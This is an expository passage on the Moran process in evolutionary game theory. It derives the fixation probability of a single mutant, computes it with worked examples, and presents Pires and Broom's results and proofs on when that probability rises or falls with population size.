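# How the fixation probability of a single mutant changes with population size in finite evolutionary games

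## The Moran process with game payoffs

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play a game against one another and reproduce according to their payoffs. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy, so strategies with high payoffs tend to spread. In a finite population, chance also matters. A mutant, meaning an individual with a new strategy, may die before it leaves any offspring, however good its strategy is, or its descendants may replace the other N − 1 individuals, called residents. The mutant's fixation probability, ρ_N, is the probability of this complete takeover in a population of size N.

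The probability ρ_N that a single mutant takes over a population of size N always falls as N grows if the mutant's fitness relative to the residents is fixed. In a game, though, an individual's payoff depends on whom it meets, and adding residents changes whom everyone meets. Pires and Broom (2022), in *More can be better*, found that ρ_N can rise with N, over part or all of the range of sizes, for twelve of the 24 possible rankings of a two-strategy game's four payoffs.

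### One birth and one death at a time

The usual model for this question is the Moran process. The statistician Patrick Moran proposed it in 1958, in *Random processes in genetics*, by changing an older model of Sewall Wright's so that births and deaths happen singly and generations overlap. The population keeps a constant size N, and each time step consists of two events:

1. One individual reproduces. Each individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness.
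2. One individual dies, each of the N with the same chance 1/N, and the newborn takes its place.

For the first event, the choice of a parent, Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, suggest picturing a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have larger sections. Selection acts only through births, because fitness does not affect which individual dies. In the version game theorists use, the newborn always copies its parent's strategy, so no further mutations occur.

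Let k be the number of mutants. In one step, k goes up by one if a mutant reproduces and a resident dies, and down by one if a resident reproduces and a mutant dies. Otherwise the newborn has the same strategy as the individual it replaces, and k does not change. The states k = 0 and k = N are absorbing, meaning that the population can never leave them, because only one strategy remains to reproduce. Souza, Ferreira and Neves (2018) point out in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* that the population reaches one of these two states with probability 1, since there are finitely many states and some chance of reaching an absorbing state from each of them. The two strategies therefore cannot coexist permanently, even in games where an infinite population would settle into a stable mixture.

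### From payoffs to fitness

In the original Moran process, an individual's fitness depended only on its type. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) made fitness depend on the payoffs of a game. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) worked out how selection on two strategies varies with population size in this version of the process.

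The mutant plays strategy A and the residents play strategy B. Four positive numbers describe the game:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A (mutant) earns | a | b |
| B (resident) earns | c | d |

The list [a, b, c, d] is a compact way to write the same game. Everyone meets everyone else equally often, and nobody meets itself. When there are k mutants, each mutant has k − 1 other mutants and N − k residents to play against, while each resident has k mutants and N − k − 1 other residents. The average payoffs are

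mutant: [a(k − 1) + b(N − k)] / (N − 1)

resident: [ck + d(N − k − 1)] / (N − 1)

Not everything that affects reproduction comes from the game. Nowak and colleagues therefore gave every individual a background fitness of 1 and mixed it with the payoff, using a selection strength w between 0 and 1:

fitness = 1 − w + w × (average payoff)

At w = 0 the game has no effect and everyone has fitness 1. At w = 1 fitness equals the payoff. Using an intermediate w is equivalent to replacing each payoff x in the table with 1 − w + wx. This changes the payoffs but not their ranking, so Pires and Broom do most of their analysis at w = 1.

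In small populations, the rule that individuals do not play against themselves can reverse the direction of selection. Taylor and colleagues give the example of the game [3.1, 1.02, 3, 1]. Strategy A earns slightly more than B against either opponent, so A is always fitter in an infinite population. In a population of 21 or fewer, however, B is fitter whatever the number of mutants. This is because a mutant has one fewer mutant to play against than a resident does, and both strategies earn much more against mutants than against residents. In small populations, the loss from this missing encounter outweighs A's small advantage, but its effect on the average payoff shrinks as the population grows.

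In the extreme case of N = 2, the one mutant and one resident can only meet each other, so the mutant earns b, the resident earns c, and the payoffs a and d do not matter. Selection favours the mutant exactly when b is greater than c. Taylor and colleagues connect this with spite in W. D. Hamilton's sense, since a strategy in such a small population can do well by lowering its opponent's payoff as well as by raising its own.

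### Three classes of game

In an infinite population, chance averages out. Apart from ties, what happens depends on which type does better against mutants (a compared with c) and which does better against residents (b compared with d). These two comparisons divide two-strategy games into three classes.

In a dominance game, one strategy earns more than the other whichever strategy the opponent plays, and it takes over in an infinite population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous example, a defector earns more than a cooperator whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators each earn more than two defectors.

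In an anti-coordination game, each strategy does better than the other when it is rare (a < c and b > d), so an infinite population ends up with a stable mixture of the two. In Hawk-Dove, for example, hawks fight over a resource and doves give way, so a hawk does well among doves but badly among other hawks.

A coordination game rewards whichever strategy is already common (a > c and b < d). An infinite population then ends up all A or all B, depending on whether the initial fraction of A is above or below a threshold. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets almost nothing. A hare is a smaller but safer catch.

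Pires and Broom give an example of each game, with a different mutant in each:

| Game | Mutant | [a, b, c, d] | Payoff ordering | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defector | [2, 4, 1.9, 2.1] | b > d > a > c | dominance |
| Hawk-Dove | dove | [5.5, 5, 6, 3] | c > a > b > d | anti-coordination |
| Stag Hunt | stag hunter | [50, 1, 18, 2] | a > c > d > b | coordination |

In an infinite population with these numbers, the Hawk-Dove game settles at 80% doves, and in the Stag Hunt, stag hunters spread once they make up more than one thirty-third of the population. A single stag hunter in a large population starts far below that threshold, so its descendants can take over only if chance first raises their share above it.

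The fixation probability depends on which strategy is the mutant as well as on the game. Exchanging the two roles swaps a with d and b with c, so the game for a lone cooperator among defectors is [2.1, 1.9, 4, 2]. The ordering becomes c > a > d > b, and the mutant is now the dominated strategy. The 24 orderings of four distinct payoffs therefore represent twelve games, in each of which either strategy can be the mutant.

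### Deriving the fixation probability

Write f_k for the fitness of a mutant and g_k for that of a resident when there are k mutants. The probability that k rises in one step is the chance that a mutant reproduces times the chance that a resident dies:

P(k → k + 1) = k f_k / [k f_k + (N − k) g_k] × (N − k)/N

The probability that it falls is the chance that a resident reproduces times the chance that a mutant dies:

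P(k → k − 1) = (N − k) g_k / [k f_k + (N − k) g_k] × k/N

Dividing the second by the first, everything cancels except the two fitnesses. This quotient is the fitness ratio, γ_k = g_k/f_k. It is below 1 when the mutants are fitter and above 1 when the residents are. At w = 1 the factors of N − 1 cancel too, which leaves

γ_k = [ck + d(N − k − 1)] / [a(k − 1) + b(N − k)]

Now let φ_k be the probability that the mutants eventually take over when there are k of them. The ends are known, φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1, and the quantity wanted is φ_1, which is ρ_N. For any k in between, consider what the next step can do. The population moves up, moves down or stays, and its prospects from then on are those of the state it has reached:

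φ_k = P(k → k − 1) φ_{k−1} + P(k → k) φ_k + P(k → k + 1) φ_{k+1}

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the equation rearranges into a statement about differences:

φ_{k+1} − φ_k = γ_k (φ_k − φ_{k−1})

Each difference is the improvement in the mutants' prospects that one more mutant brings, and each is γ_k times the one before. The first difference, φ_1 − φ_0, is ρ_N itself. The second is therefore γ_1 ρ_N, the third γ_1γ_2 ρ_N, and so on up to the last, which is γ_1γ_2…γ_{N−1} ρ_N. Together the N differences must carry φ from 0 to 1, so they sum to 1. Taking out the common factor ρ_N gives

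ρ_N = 1 / (1 + Σ_j Π_{k≤j} γ_k), with j running from 1 to N − 1

or, without the symbols for sum and product,

ρ_N = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2…γ_{N−1})

Taylor and colleagues took the formula from Karlin and Taylor's 1975 textbook on stochastic processes. It holds for any process that moves one step up or down at a time between two absorbing states, and the game affects it only through the γ_k. The ratio when there is a single mutant, γ_1, is a factor in every product, whereas γ_{N−1} appears only in the last. A disadvantage while mutants are few therefore lowers ρ_N more than an equal disadvantage when they are close to fixation.

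The textbook chapter *Moran Process* has an example small enough to do by hand. Four students share a reading group. Three cite the standard textbook and one has started to cite a new preprint. With the preprint as the mutant strategy the game is [2, 1, 0, 3], a coordination game. When there is one preprint-citer, its payoffs over three encounters add up to 3 and each textbook-citer's add up to 6. The chance that the preprint gains a follower in one step is 1/7 × 3/4 = 3/28, and the chance that it loses its only one is 6/7 × 1/4 = 6/28. Their ratio is 2, just as γ_1 = 6/3 requires. The other ratios are γ_2 = 3/4 and γ_3 = 0, the last because a lone textbook-citer among three preprint-citers earns nothing and so never reproduces. Hence

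ρ_4 = 1 / (1 + 2 + 2 × 3/4 + 0) = 2/9

or about 0.222. The chapter also simulates the process 2,000 times, and the preprint takes over in a fraction 0.211 of the runs.

### Neutral drift and constant fitness

Two cases without a real game show the effect of population size alone. The simpler is neutral drift, in which mutant and resident always have the same fitness. Every γ_k equals 1, so every product equals 1, the denominator sums to N, and the fixation probability is 1/N. Symmetry gives the same result, because the whole population will eventually descend from exactly one of its present members, and under neutrality each of the N is equally likely to be that one. The value 1/N is also the benchmark for judging whether selection helps a mutant.

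In the second case the mutant has a constant relative fitness r, so that it is always r times as fit as a resident, whatever the mixture. The game [r, r, 1, 1] produces this at w = 1, since neither strategy's payoff depends on the opponent. Now every γ_k equals 1/r, and the denominator is a geometric series:

ρ_N = 1 / (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^−N)

The closed form on the right needs r ≠ 1; at r = 1 the series gives 1/N again.

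The series also shows why ρ_N falls as N increases. Going from N to N + 1 adds the term r^−N to the denominator and leaves the other terms unchanged. The new term is positive for every r, so ρ_N falls for both advantageous and harmful mutants. A mutant with r = 2 takes over with probability 2/3 in a population of two and 4/7 in a population of three, and this probability continues to fall towards 1/2 as the population grows.

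| Relative fitness r | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.1 | 0.524 | 0.366 | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.091 |
| 1 (neutral) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.032 | 0.001 | below 10^−30 |

The fixation probability falls at very different rates across the rows. For r = 2, nearly all of the decline happens by N = 10, because each extra term is half the size of the one before it. The lineage of a mutant this fit is most likely to die out while it is small, and once it is large, a few more residents hardly change its chances. For r = 0.5, each extra term is twice the one before it, and the fixation probability roughly halves with every resident added.

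With game payoffs, adding a resident still adds a term to the denominator, but it also changes the existing terms, because γ_k depends on N as well as on k. If the early ratios drop far enough, the denominator can shrink despite the extra term. In the table of games, the stag hunter's fixation probability rises from 0.0526 at N = 2 to 0.0554 at N = 3, while the defector's falls from 0.678 to 0.550. At N = 2 the only hare hunter always meets the stag hunter and earns 18, while the stag hunter earns 1, so γ_1 is 18. At N = 3 each hare hunter meets the other hare hunter half the time, for a payoff of 2, and its average drops to 10. The lone stag hunter still earns 1, so γ_1 is now 10. The stag hunter's denominator therefore falls from 1 + 18 = 19 to 1 + 10 + 7.06 = 18.06.

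## Computing the curve and recognising its shape

The denominator of ρ_N is 1 plus a sum of N − 1 products, each of which repeats the one before it with one more ratio attached. A program that multiplies out every product from scratch evaluates N(N − 1)/2 ratios. Taking out common factors removes the repetition:

1/ρ_N = 1 + γ_1(1 + γ_2(1 + γ_3(1 + … (1 + γ_{N−1}) … )))

The calculation runs from the innermost bracket outwards:

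1. Set R = 1.
2. For k = N − 1, then N − 2, and so on down to 1, replace R with 1 + γ_k R.
3. At the end, ρ_N = 1/R.

This calculation uses each ratio only once, so it takes N − 1 steps. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same recursion to compute fixation times. For the fixation probability, it uses an equally short loop that starts from γ_1 and keeps the latest product in memory.

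Changing N changes every ratio, so each population size needs its own run. Even so, the whole curve from N = 2 to N = 1,000 takes about 500,000 steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. Two convenient tests of the program are the reading-group game, where ρ_4 = 2/9, and the closed form for constant fitness.

### Overflow and rounding

Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot store numbers above about 10^308. Hindersin and colleagues give an example with strong selection and fitness that grows exponentially with payoff. In a population of only 20, a single ratio reaches about 10^84, so the product of four such ratios exceeds the limit. When fitness is linear in payoff, overflow occurs at larger population sizes. With constant fitness r = 0.5, R roughly doubles at each step and overflows at a population of a little over 1,000.

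Overflow can also make the program return a fixation probability of zero when the true value is not small. Partway through the loop, 1/R is the probability that k mutants reach fixation before their number falls to k − 1. In an anti-coordination game with a large population, this probability can be tiny when mutants are already common, even if a single mutant has a good chance of taking over. R then overflows before the loop finishes.

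The program solves the problem by storing L = ln R instead of R. L starts at 0, and at each step the program computes x = L + ln γ_k and replaces L with ln(1 + e^x). When x is positive, the equivalent form x + ln(1 + e^−x) avoids large exponentials. At the end, ln ρ_N = −L.

Rounding matters when the curve is nearly flat. With r = 2, ρ_N keeps falling towards 1/2 as N grows, but beyond about N = 50 its difference from 1/2 is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to represent. A tiny apparent rise there may be only a rounding error. If the payoffs are fractions, exact fractional arithmetic shows whether the rise is real.

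### Why simulation is a poor substitute

The alternative is to simulate the Moran process many times and count the takeovers. This estimates ρ_N well enough for many purposes, but the turns in these curves can be so shallow that the estimation error hides them. In the dove example below, ρ_8 and ρ_9 differ by 0.0012, and ρ_9 and ρ_10 by 0.0008. The reading group's estimate from 2,000 simulated runs was off by 0.011, about nine times the larger difference.

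Estimating ρ_9 to within 0.0004 with 95% confidence would take about 4 million runs, and each neighbouring population size would need about as many. Hindersin and colleagues base their stopping rule on Chebyshev's inequality, which they call very conservative. That rule would require about 22 million runs for the same estimate.

The runs can also be long. In an anti-coordination game, selection keeps pushing the population back towards a mixture of the two strategies, and the run ends only when chance overcomes that push. The exact calculation takes the same time for any game. Simulation is still useful for checking a program and for populations too complicated for the formula.

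### A dove among hawks

Take the Hawk-Dove game [5.5, 5, 6, 3], with a dove as the mutant. Putting these payoffs into the general expression for the fitness ratio and simplifying gives

γ_k = 6(N + k − 1) / (10N + k − 11)

For N = 4 the three ratios are γ_1 = 24/30 = 0.8, γ_2 = 30/31 ≈ 0.968 and γ_3 = 36/32 = 1.125. The loop then goes

R = 1

R = 1 + 1.125 × 1 = 2.125

R = 1 + 0.968 × 2.125 = 3.056

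R = 1 + 0.8 × 3.056 = 3.445

and ρ_4 = 1/3.445 = 0.290. The same procedure at other sizes gives the curve:

| N | ρ_N |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4545 |
| 3 | 0.3415 |
| 4 | 0.2903 |
| 5 | 0.2630 |
| 6 | 0.2477 |
| 7 | 0.2392 |
| 8 | 0.2351 |
| 9 | 0.2338 |
| 10 | 0.2347 |
| 20 | 0.2834 |
| 50 | 0.3662 |

The dove's chance of taking over halves between N = 2 and N = 9, then starts to rise. By N = 50 it has recovered most of the loss, and it keeps rising towards a limit of 0.4. A single dove in a population of 50 is more likely to take over than one in a population of three, even though it has 49 hawks to replace instead of two.

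Broom, Hadjichrysanthou and Rychtář (2010), in *Evolutionary games on graphs and the speed of the evolutionary process*, had already noticed such a rise while comparing population structures. They remarked in passing that when fights are costly, a mutant dove's advantage in a fully mixed population grows with population size, provided the population is not too small. For the dove's game in their example, [7.5, 5, 10, 1], the formula gives a minimum fixation probability of ρ_N = 0.237 at N = 5.

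### What one more resident does

Pires and Broom explain the turn by the same two effects that raised the stag hunter's chances at N = 3. An extra resident adds a term to the denominator but can also shrink the existing terms.

For the dove, the two effects on the denominator are:

| Change in N | Terms already there | New term | Net change | ρ_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | −0.300 | +1.029 | +0.729 | falls |
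| 5 to 6 | −0.384 | +0.620 | +0.235 | falls |
| 8 to 9 | −0.348 | +0.370 | +0.022 | falls |
| 9 to 10 | −0.327 | +0.311 | −0.015 | rises |

The existing terms shrink by a similar amount each time, between 0.3 and 0.4. The amount the extra resident adds drops much faster, from more than 1 to less than a third, and at N = 10 it falls below the reduction in the existing terms.

The gain comes from hawks lowering one another's payoffs. A lone dove earns 5 from every hawk it meets. In a population of two, the hawk meets only the dove and earns 6, so γ_1 is 1.2 and selection acts against the dove. In larger populations, hawks also meet one another and earn only 3 from each of those encounters, so their average payoff drops and γ_1 falls to 0.9 at N = 3 and 0.67 at N = 10. Adding hawks therefore helps the dove's lineage early on, when it is most at risk of dying out.

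The new term is the product of all the ratios, γ_1γ_2…γ_{N−1}. In a large population, doves are fitter until they make up about 80% of it, so most of the ratios are below 1. The last few are above 1 because a hawk does better than the doves once hawks are rare. As N grows, more ratios are below 1 and the product gets smaller.

### Eight shapes

Pires and Broom computed curves for games of every payoff ordering and found eight shapes. Each has a code made up of its successive trends, U for up and D for down, followed by P if the large-population limit is positive or 0 if it is zero. They published one example of each:

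| Code | Course of ρ_N as N grows | Example [a, b, c, d] | Type of mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP | always falls, to a positive limit | [80, 6, 1, 1.5] | dominant strategy |
| D0 | always falls, to zero | [2, 1, 3, 4] | dominated strategy |
| DUP | falls, then rises to a positive limit | [3, 4, 2, 1] | dominant strategy |
| UP | always rises, to a positive limit | [10, 3, 2, 1] | dominant strategy |
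| UDP | rises, then falls to a positive limit | [20, 3, 1.9, 1.1] | dominant strategy |
| UD0 | rises, then falls to zero | [13, 0.5, 3, 1] | coordination game |
| DUDP | falls, rises, then falls to a positive limit | [8, 1.8, 2, 0.9] | dominant strategy |
| DUD0 | falls, rises, then falls to zero | [3, 2, 4, 1.235] | anti-coordination game |

The dove's curve above and the curve for the Prisoner's Dilemma defector [2, 4, 1.9, 2.1] are both DUP, although the first step of the defector's curve looks just like the decline under constant fitness.

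Computing ρ_N for successive population sizes and noting each change of direction gives the shape of a new game's curve. The turns may be close together or far apart. In the UD0 example, ρ_N peaks at 0.155 when N = 6. The UDP example peaks at 0.656 when N = 9, then falls towards 0.633. The DUDP example reaches its minimum of 0.469 at N = 3 and its maximum of 0.508 near N = 22.

A scan that stops too early gives the wrong code. For example, a scan of the dove's curve that ends at N = 9 shows only a decline. A scan also cannot determine the last letter of the code, because a curve that is still falling at N = 1,000 may approach either zero or a positive value. Finding that letter requires a separate calculation of the limit, and detecting a rise that begins beyond the largest computed size requires a separate test.

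### Results for the 24 payoff orderings

Pires and Broom restricted their study to games with four distinct, positive payoffs and sorted the curves by payoff ordering. The twelve orderings in which they found rises are:

| Type of mutant | Payoff ordering | Shapes observed |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | b > d > a > c (defector) | DP, DUP |
| | b > a > d > c | DP, DUP |
| | b > a > c > d | DP, DUP, UP |
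| | a > b > c > d | DP, DUP, UP, UDP, DUDP |
| | a > c > b > d | DP, DUP, UP, UDP, DUDP |
| Anti-coordination game | c > a > b > d (dove) | DUP, D0, DUD0 |
| | b > d > c > a (hawk) | DP, DUP, D0, DUD0 |
| | b > c > a > d | DUP, UP |
| | c > b > d > a | D0, DUD0 |
| | b > c > d > a | DUP, UP, D0, DUD0 |
| | c > b > a > d | DUP, D0, DUD0 |
| Coordination game | a > c > d > b (stag hunter) | D0, UD0, DUD0 |

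The table includes all six anti-coordination orderings and five of the six in which the mutant plays the dominant strategy. The only mutants from a coordination game are stag hunters, and no mutant plays a dominated strategy.

In the other twelve orderings, every curve that Pires and Broom computed falls throughout. For nine of these they proved that it must:

- a > b > d > c, where the mutant plays the dominant strategy;
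- d > c > a > b, d > c > b > a and c > d > b > a, where it plays the dominated one;
- d > b > a > c (the hare hunter), a > d > b > c, d > a > c > b, a > d > c > b and d > a > b > c, which are coordination games.

The remaining three are c > a > d > b (the cooperator in a Prisoner's Dilemma), d > b > c > a and c > d > a > b. The mutant is the dominated strategy in each. The evidence for these three is a numerical search that found no counterexample. Pires and Broom describe the search as systematic and covering a wide choice of values, but they do not report which payoffs they tried or the largest population they tested. They could have missed a rise that occurs only with unusual payoffs or in very large populations.

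The evidence for the twelve orderings with rises also comes from computed examples, but a single game in which ρ_{N+1} exceeds ρ_N proves that rises are possible under its ordering. Anyone can check such a game with the formula. Pires and Broom also proved that a certain condition on the payoffs guarantees a rise from N = 2 to N = 3.

The lists of shapes are less certain. If a shape is missing from a row, the search did not find it, and the full set could be longer, since Pires and Broom say only that there are "at least 8". The UP label also depends on numerical evidence, because they have no theorem that a curve must always rise.

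The payoff ordering alone does not usually determine the curve's shape. The UP and UDP examples, [10, 3, 2, 1] and [20, 3, 1.9, 1.1], share the ordering a > b > c > d, and other games with that ordering have curves that only fall. *The evolution of multiplayer cooperation and complex social behaviour* (Pires, 2024) later summarised the result by saying that new strategies are more likely to fixate in larger populations "for half of all pairwise games". "Half" here means twelve of the 24 orderings, not the share of games whose curves rise, which would depend on how the payoffs were chosen. In many games whose curves do rise, ρ_N increases over only part of the range of population sizes. The table narrows down the possible shapes for a particular game, but the curve still has to be computed.

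## Proving that the fixation probability always falls

Only a proof can rule out a rise beyond the largest computed population. Pires and Broom found two conditions on the four payoffs, each of which guarantees that ρ_N falls at every step from N = 2 onwards. Both proofs work with the denominator of ρ_N:

D_N = 1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2…γ_{N−1}

Since ρ_N = 1/D_N, the fixation probability falls exactly when D_N grows with N. D_{N+1} has one more term than D_N. The proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 set aside one term of D_{N+1}, pair the others with the terms of D_N, and show that each is at least as large as its partner. Since the term set aside is positive, D_{N+1} is larger than D_N. The proof of Theorem 1 sets aside the last term, and the proof of Theorem 2 sets aside the first. In both, γ_k(N) is the fitness ratio with k mutants in a population of size N, all payoffs are positive, and w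 = 1.

### Theorem 1: one more resident

Theorem 1. If b < a and c ≤ d, or if b ≥ a and bc ≤ ad, then ρ_N falls each time N increases by one.

D_{N+1} has one more term than D_N, the product of all N ratios. Its other terms match those of D_N in order, with 1 matching 1, γ_1(N+1) matching γ_1(N), and so on. If γ_k(N+1) ≥ γ_k(N) for every k from 1 to N − 1, each of these terms is at least as large as the matching term in D_N. The extra term is positive, so D_{N+1} > D_N.

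It remains to find out when the ratios behave this way. Write γ_k(N) = G/F, where G and F are the total payoffs of a resident and a mutant over their N − 1 encounters:

G = ck + d(N − k − 1)

F = a(k − 1) + b(N − k)

An extra resident gives every other resident one more encounter, worth d, and every mutant one more encounter, worth b. The new ratio is therefore (G + d)/(F + b), which lies between G/F and d/b. In other words, adding a resident moves the ratio towards d/b, so the ratio does not fall as long as G/F ≤ d/b, or bG ≤ dF. Written out, this is

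bck + bd(N − k − 1) ≤ ad(k − 1) + bd(N − k)

and after cancelling,

(bc − ad)k ≤ (b − a)d

The inequality no longer contains N. Because the theorem covers all population sizes, the inequality must hold for every positive integer k. There are two cases.

- If b < a, the right-hand side is negative. At k = 1 the inequality reads bc − ad ≤ bd − ad, which simplifies to c ≤ d. When that holds, bc − ad is negative, and a larger k only makes the left-hand side more negative, so the inequality holds for every k.
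- If b ≥ a, the right-hand side is zero or positive. When bc ≤ ad, the left-hand side is never positive and the inequality always holds. When bc > ad, the left-hand side grows with k and eventually exceeds any fixed number.

The condition bc ≤ ad is easier to interpret as c/a ≤ d/b. It means that residents do at least as well relative to mutants when the opponent is a resident as when it is a mutant, so extra residents are good for residents. Constant fitness, the game [r, r, 1, 1], satisfies the condition with equality for every r, so the decline under constant fitness is a special case of Theorem 1.

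The argument can also show that the fixation probability falls from one population size N to the next. Souza and colleagues observe that, at a fixed N, the relative fitness of the two strategies either changes in one direction as k increases or stays constant. So if γ_1(N) and γ_{N−1}(N) are both at most d/b, all the ratios between them are too, and ρ_{N+1} is smaller than ρ_N.

### Hare hunters and donation-game defectors

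Exchanging the roles in the Stag Hunt [50, 1, 18, 2] makes a hare hunter the mutant and gives the game [2, 18, 1, 50]. Here b is greater than a, and bc = 18 is less than ad = 100, so Theorem 1 applies. It also applies to any other positive payoffs with the same ordering, d > b > a > c, because multiplying c < a by b < d gives bc < ad. A lone hare hunter's chance of taking over therefore falls with population size in every Stag Hunt with this ordering.

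The donation game is a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost C to give the other player a benefit B, which is larger than C, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Everyone also receives a baseline payoff K, large enough (K > C) to keep all payoffs positive. With a defector as the mutant,

a = K, b = K + B, c = K − C, d = K + B − C

Again b is greater than a, and

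bc − ad = (K + B)(K − C) − K(K + B − C) = −BC

This is negative for any baseline, so the defector's fixation probability always falls. The result also holds at every selection strength, because mixing the payoffs with background fitness replaces K by 1 − w + wK, B by wB and C by wC, which gives another donation game.

The table covers both mutants in small populations. The donation game has K = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, so its payoffs are [2, 5, 1, 4].

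| N | Hare hunter: γ_1 | Hare hunter: ρ_N | Defector: γ_1 | Defector: ρ_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.947 | 0.200 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 1.417 | 0.391 | 0.500 | 0.609 |
| 4 | 1.870 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 2.097 | 0.078 | 0.650 | 0.436 |
| 10 | 2.475 | 0.001 | 0.733 | 0.313 |

In both games γ_1 rises with N because residents earn more from one another than from the mutant. A lone stag hunter facing a hare hunter earns 1, but once there are two stag hunters, they earn 50 from each other. Cooperators likewise receive benefits from other cooperators. The reverse is true for a dove among hawks. The defector stays fitter than the cooperators at every size in the table, but its fixation probability still falls because its advantage narrows and it has more individuals to replace.

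Some Prisoner's Dilemmas are not donation games. One example is [2, 4, 1.9, 2.1], where bc − ad is 3.4 and the inequality (bc − ad)k ≤ (b − a)d holds only up to k = 1.24. This proves that the defector's fixation probability falls from N = 2 to N = 3, but not that it keeps falling, and it does rise at larger N.

### Theorem 2: one more mutant

When bc is greater than ad, extra residents can lower the ratios, and pairing the terms in order may fail. In their other proof, Pires and Broom shift the pairing by one place.

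Theorem 2. If c ≥ d ≥ b ≥ a, or if c < d, bc ≥ ad and c + d ≥ 2b, then ρ_N falls each time N increases by one.

This time set aside the leading 1 in D_{N+1}. Every other term contains the factor γ_1(N+1), so

D_{N+1} = 1 + γ_1(N+1) × [1 + γ_2(N+1) + γ_2(N+1)γ_3(N+1) + …]

The bracket has N terms and the same form as D_N, except that γ_{k+1}(N+1) stands where D_N has γ_k(N). Suppose that

γ_{k+1}(N+1) ≥ γ_k(N) for every k from 1 to N − 1, and γ_1(N+1) ≥ 1

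Then the bracket is at least D_N, multiplying it by γ_1(N+1) does not make it smaller, and D_{N+1} ≥ D_N + 1.

Going from k mutants among N to k + 1 mutants among N + 1 leaves the number of residents at N − k and adds one mutant. Each resident gains an encounter worth c and each existing mutant one worth a, so the ratio becomes (G + c)/(F + a) and moves towards c/a. It does not fall as long as aG ≤ cF:

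ack + ad(N − k − 1) ≤ ac(k − 1) + bc(N − k)

which simplifies to

a(c − d) ≤ (bc − ad)(N − k)

The number of residents, N − k, can be any positive whole number. The requirement that γ_1(N+1) ≥ 1 says that c + d(N − 1) ≥ bN, or

(d − b)N ≥ d − c for every N from 2 upwards

Whether c is smaller than d decides which values of N and k are the hardest to satisfy.

- If c < d, the left-hand side a(c − d) is negative, and the inequality holds for any number of residents exactly when bc ≥ ad. In the requirement on γ_1, the right-hand side d − c is positive, so the smallest population is the hardest case. Putting N = 2 gives 2(d − b) ≥ d − c, or c + d ≥ 2b.
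- If c ≥ d, the hardest case of the ratio inequality is a single resident, N − k = 1. It then reads ac − ad ≤ bc − ad, which simplifies to b ≥ a. The requirement on γ_1 has a right-hand side that is zero or negative, and it holds for arbitrarily large N only if d ≥ b. Together these give c ≥ d ≥ b ≥ a.

Pires and Broom print two inequalities the wrong way round, though Theorems 1 and 2 are correct as stated. The sentence before Theorem 1 gives the aim as showing ρ_{N+1} > ρ_N, which should be ρ_{N+1} < ρ_N. In the proof of Theorem 2, for the case c ≥ d, bc − ad should be at least a(c − d), not at most.

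Under the conditions of Theorem 2, the denominator of the fixation probability grows by at least 1 with each added resident, compared with exactly 1 under neutral drift, where the denominator is N. The fixation probability must therefore tend to zero at least as fast as a constant divided by N, so Theorem 2 cannot apply to mutants such as the donation-game defector, whose fixation probability does not tend to zero as the population grows.

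### Which orderings the theorems cover

The table below gives the conditions as payoff orderings. Under each of the ten orderings not listed, the fixation probability can rise as the population grows, and neither theorem applies to any game with one of these orderings.

| Payoff ordering | Mutant | Games proved to fall |
|---|---|---|
| a > b > d > c | dominant strategy | all, by Theorem 1 |
| d > c > a > b | dominated strategy | all, by Theorem 1 |
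| a > d > b > c, a > d > c > b, d > a > b > c, d > a > c > b | coordination game | all, by Theorem 1 |
| d > b > a > c | hare hunter | all, by Theorem 1 |
| c > d > b > a | dominated strategy | all, by Theorem 2 |
| d > c > b > a | dominated strategy | all: Theorem 1 if bc ≤ ad, Theorem 2 if bc ≥ ad |
| b > d > a > c | defector | those with bc ≤ ad, by Theorem 1 |
| b > a > d > c | dominant strategy | those with bc ≤ ad, by Theorem 1 |
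| d > b > c > a | dominated strategy | those with bc ≤ ad (Theorem 1) or c + d ≥ 2b (Theorem 2 if bc ≥ ad) |
| c > a > d > b | cooperator | none |
| c > d > a > b | dominated strategy | none |

Covering the games with d > c > b > a requires both theorems. Because c and d are both larger than b, these games always satisfy c + d ≥ 2b, and the sign of bc − ad determines which theorem applies.

When the selection strength w is below 1, the conditions apply to the transformed payoffs. These have the same ordering as the original payoffs, so a result that holds for every game with a given ordering holds at any selection strength. If a result holds for only some of those games, bc − ad must be recalculated from the transformed payoffs, because its sign can change with w.

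### When neither theorem applies

The curve can fall even when neither condition holds. The proofs require every ratio to move in the right direction, although only the total matters, and they do not rely on the term set aside, which also helps lower the curve. For example, the dove's curve falls until N = 9, although neither theorem applies to it.

A cooperator among defectors is a clearer example of the same thing. In the game [2.1, 1.9, 4, 2], γ_1 drops from 2.11 at N = 2 to 1.58 at N = 3, so the comparison in Theorem 1 fails at the first step. The comparison in Theorem 2 also fails there, because γ_2(3) is 2.00 and would have to be at least 2.11. The fixation probability still falls, from 0.322 to 0.174, because the new term at N = 3 is 3.16, about six times the 0.53 lost from the existing term. It then falls to 0.106 at N = 4 and 0.068 at N = 5.

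For the cooperator's ordering c > a > d > b, and for c > d > a > b, one step is easy to prove. Since c is the largest payoff, γ_2(3) = 2c/(a + b) is greater than 1, and therefore

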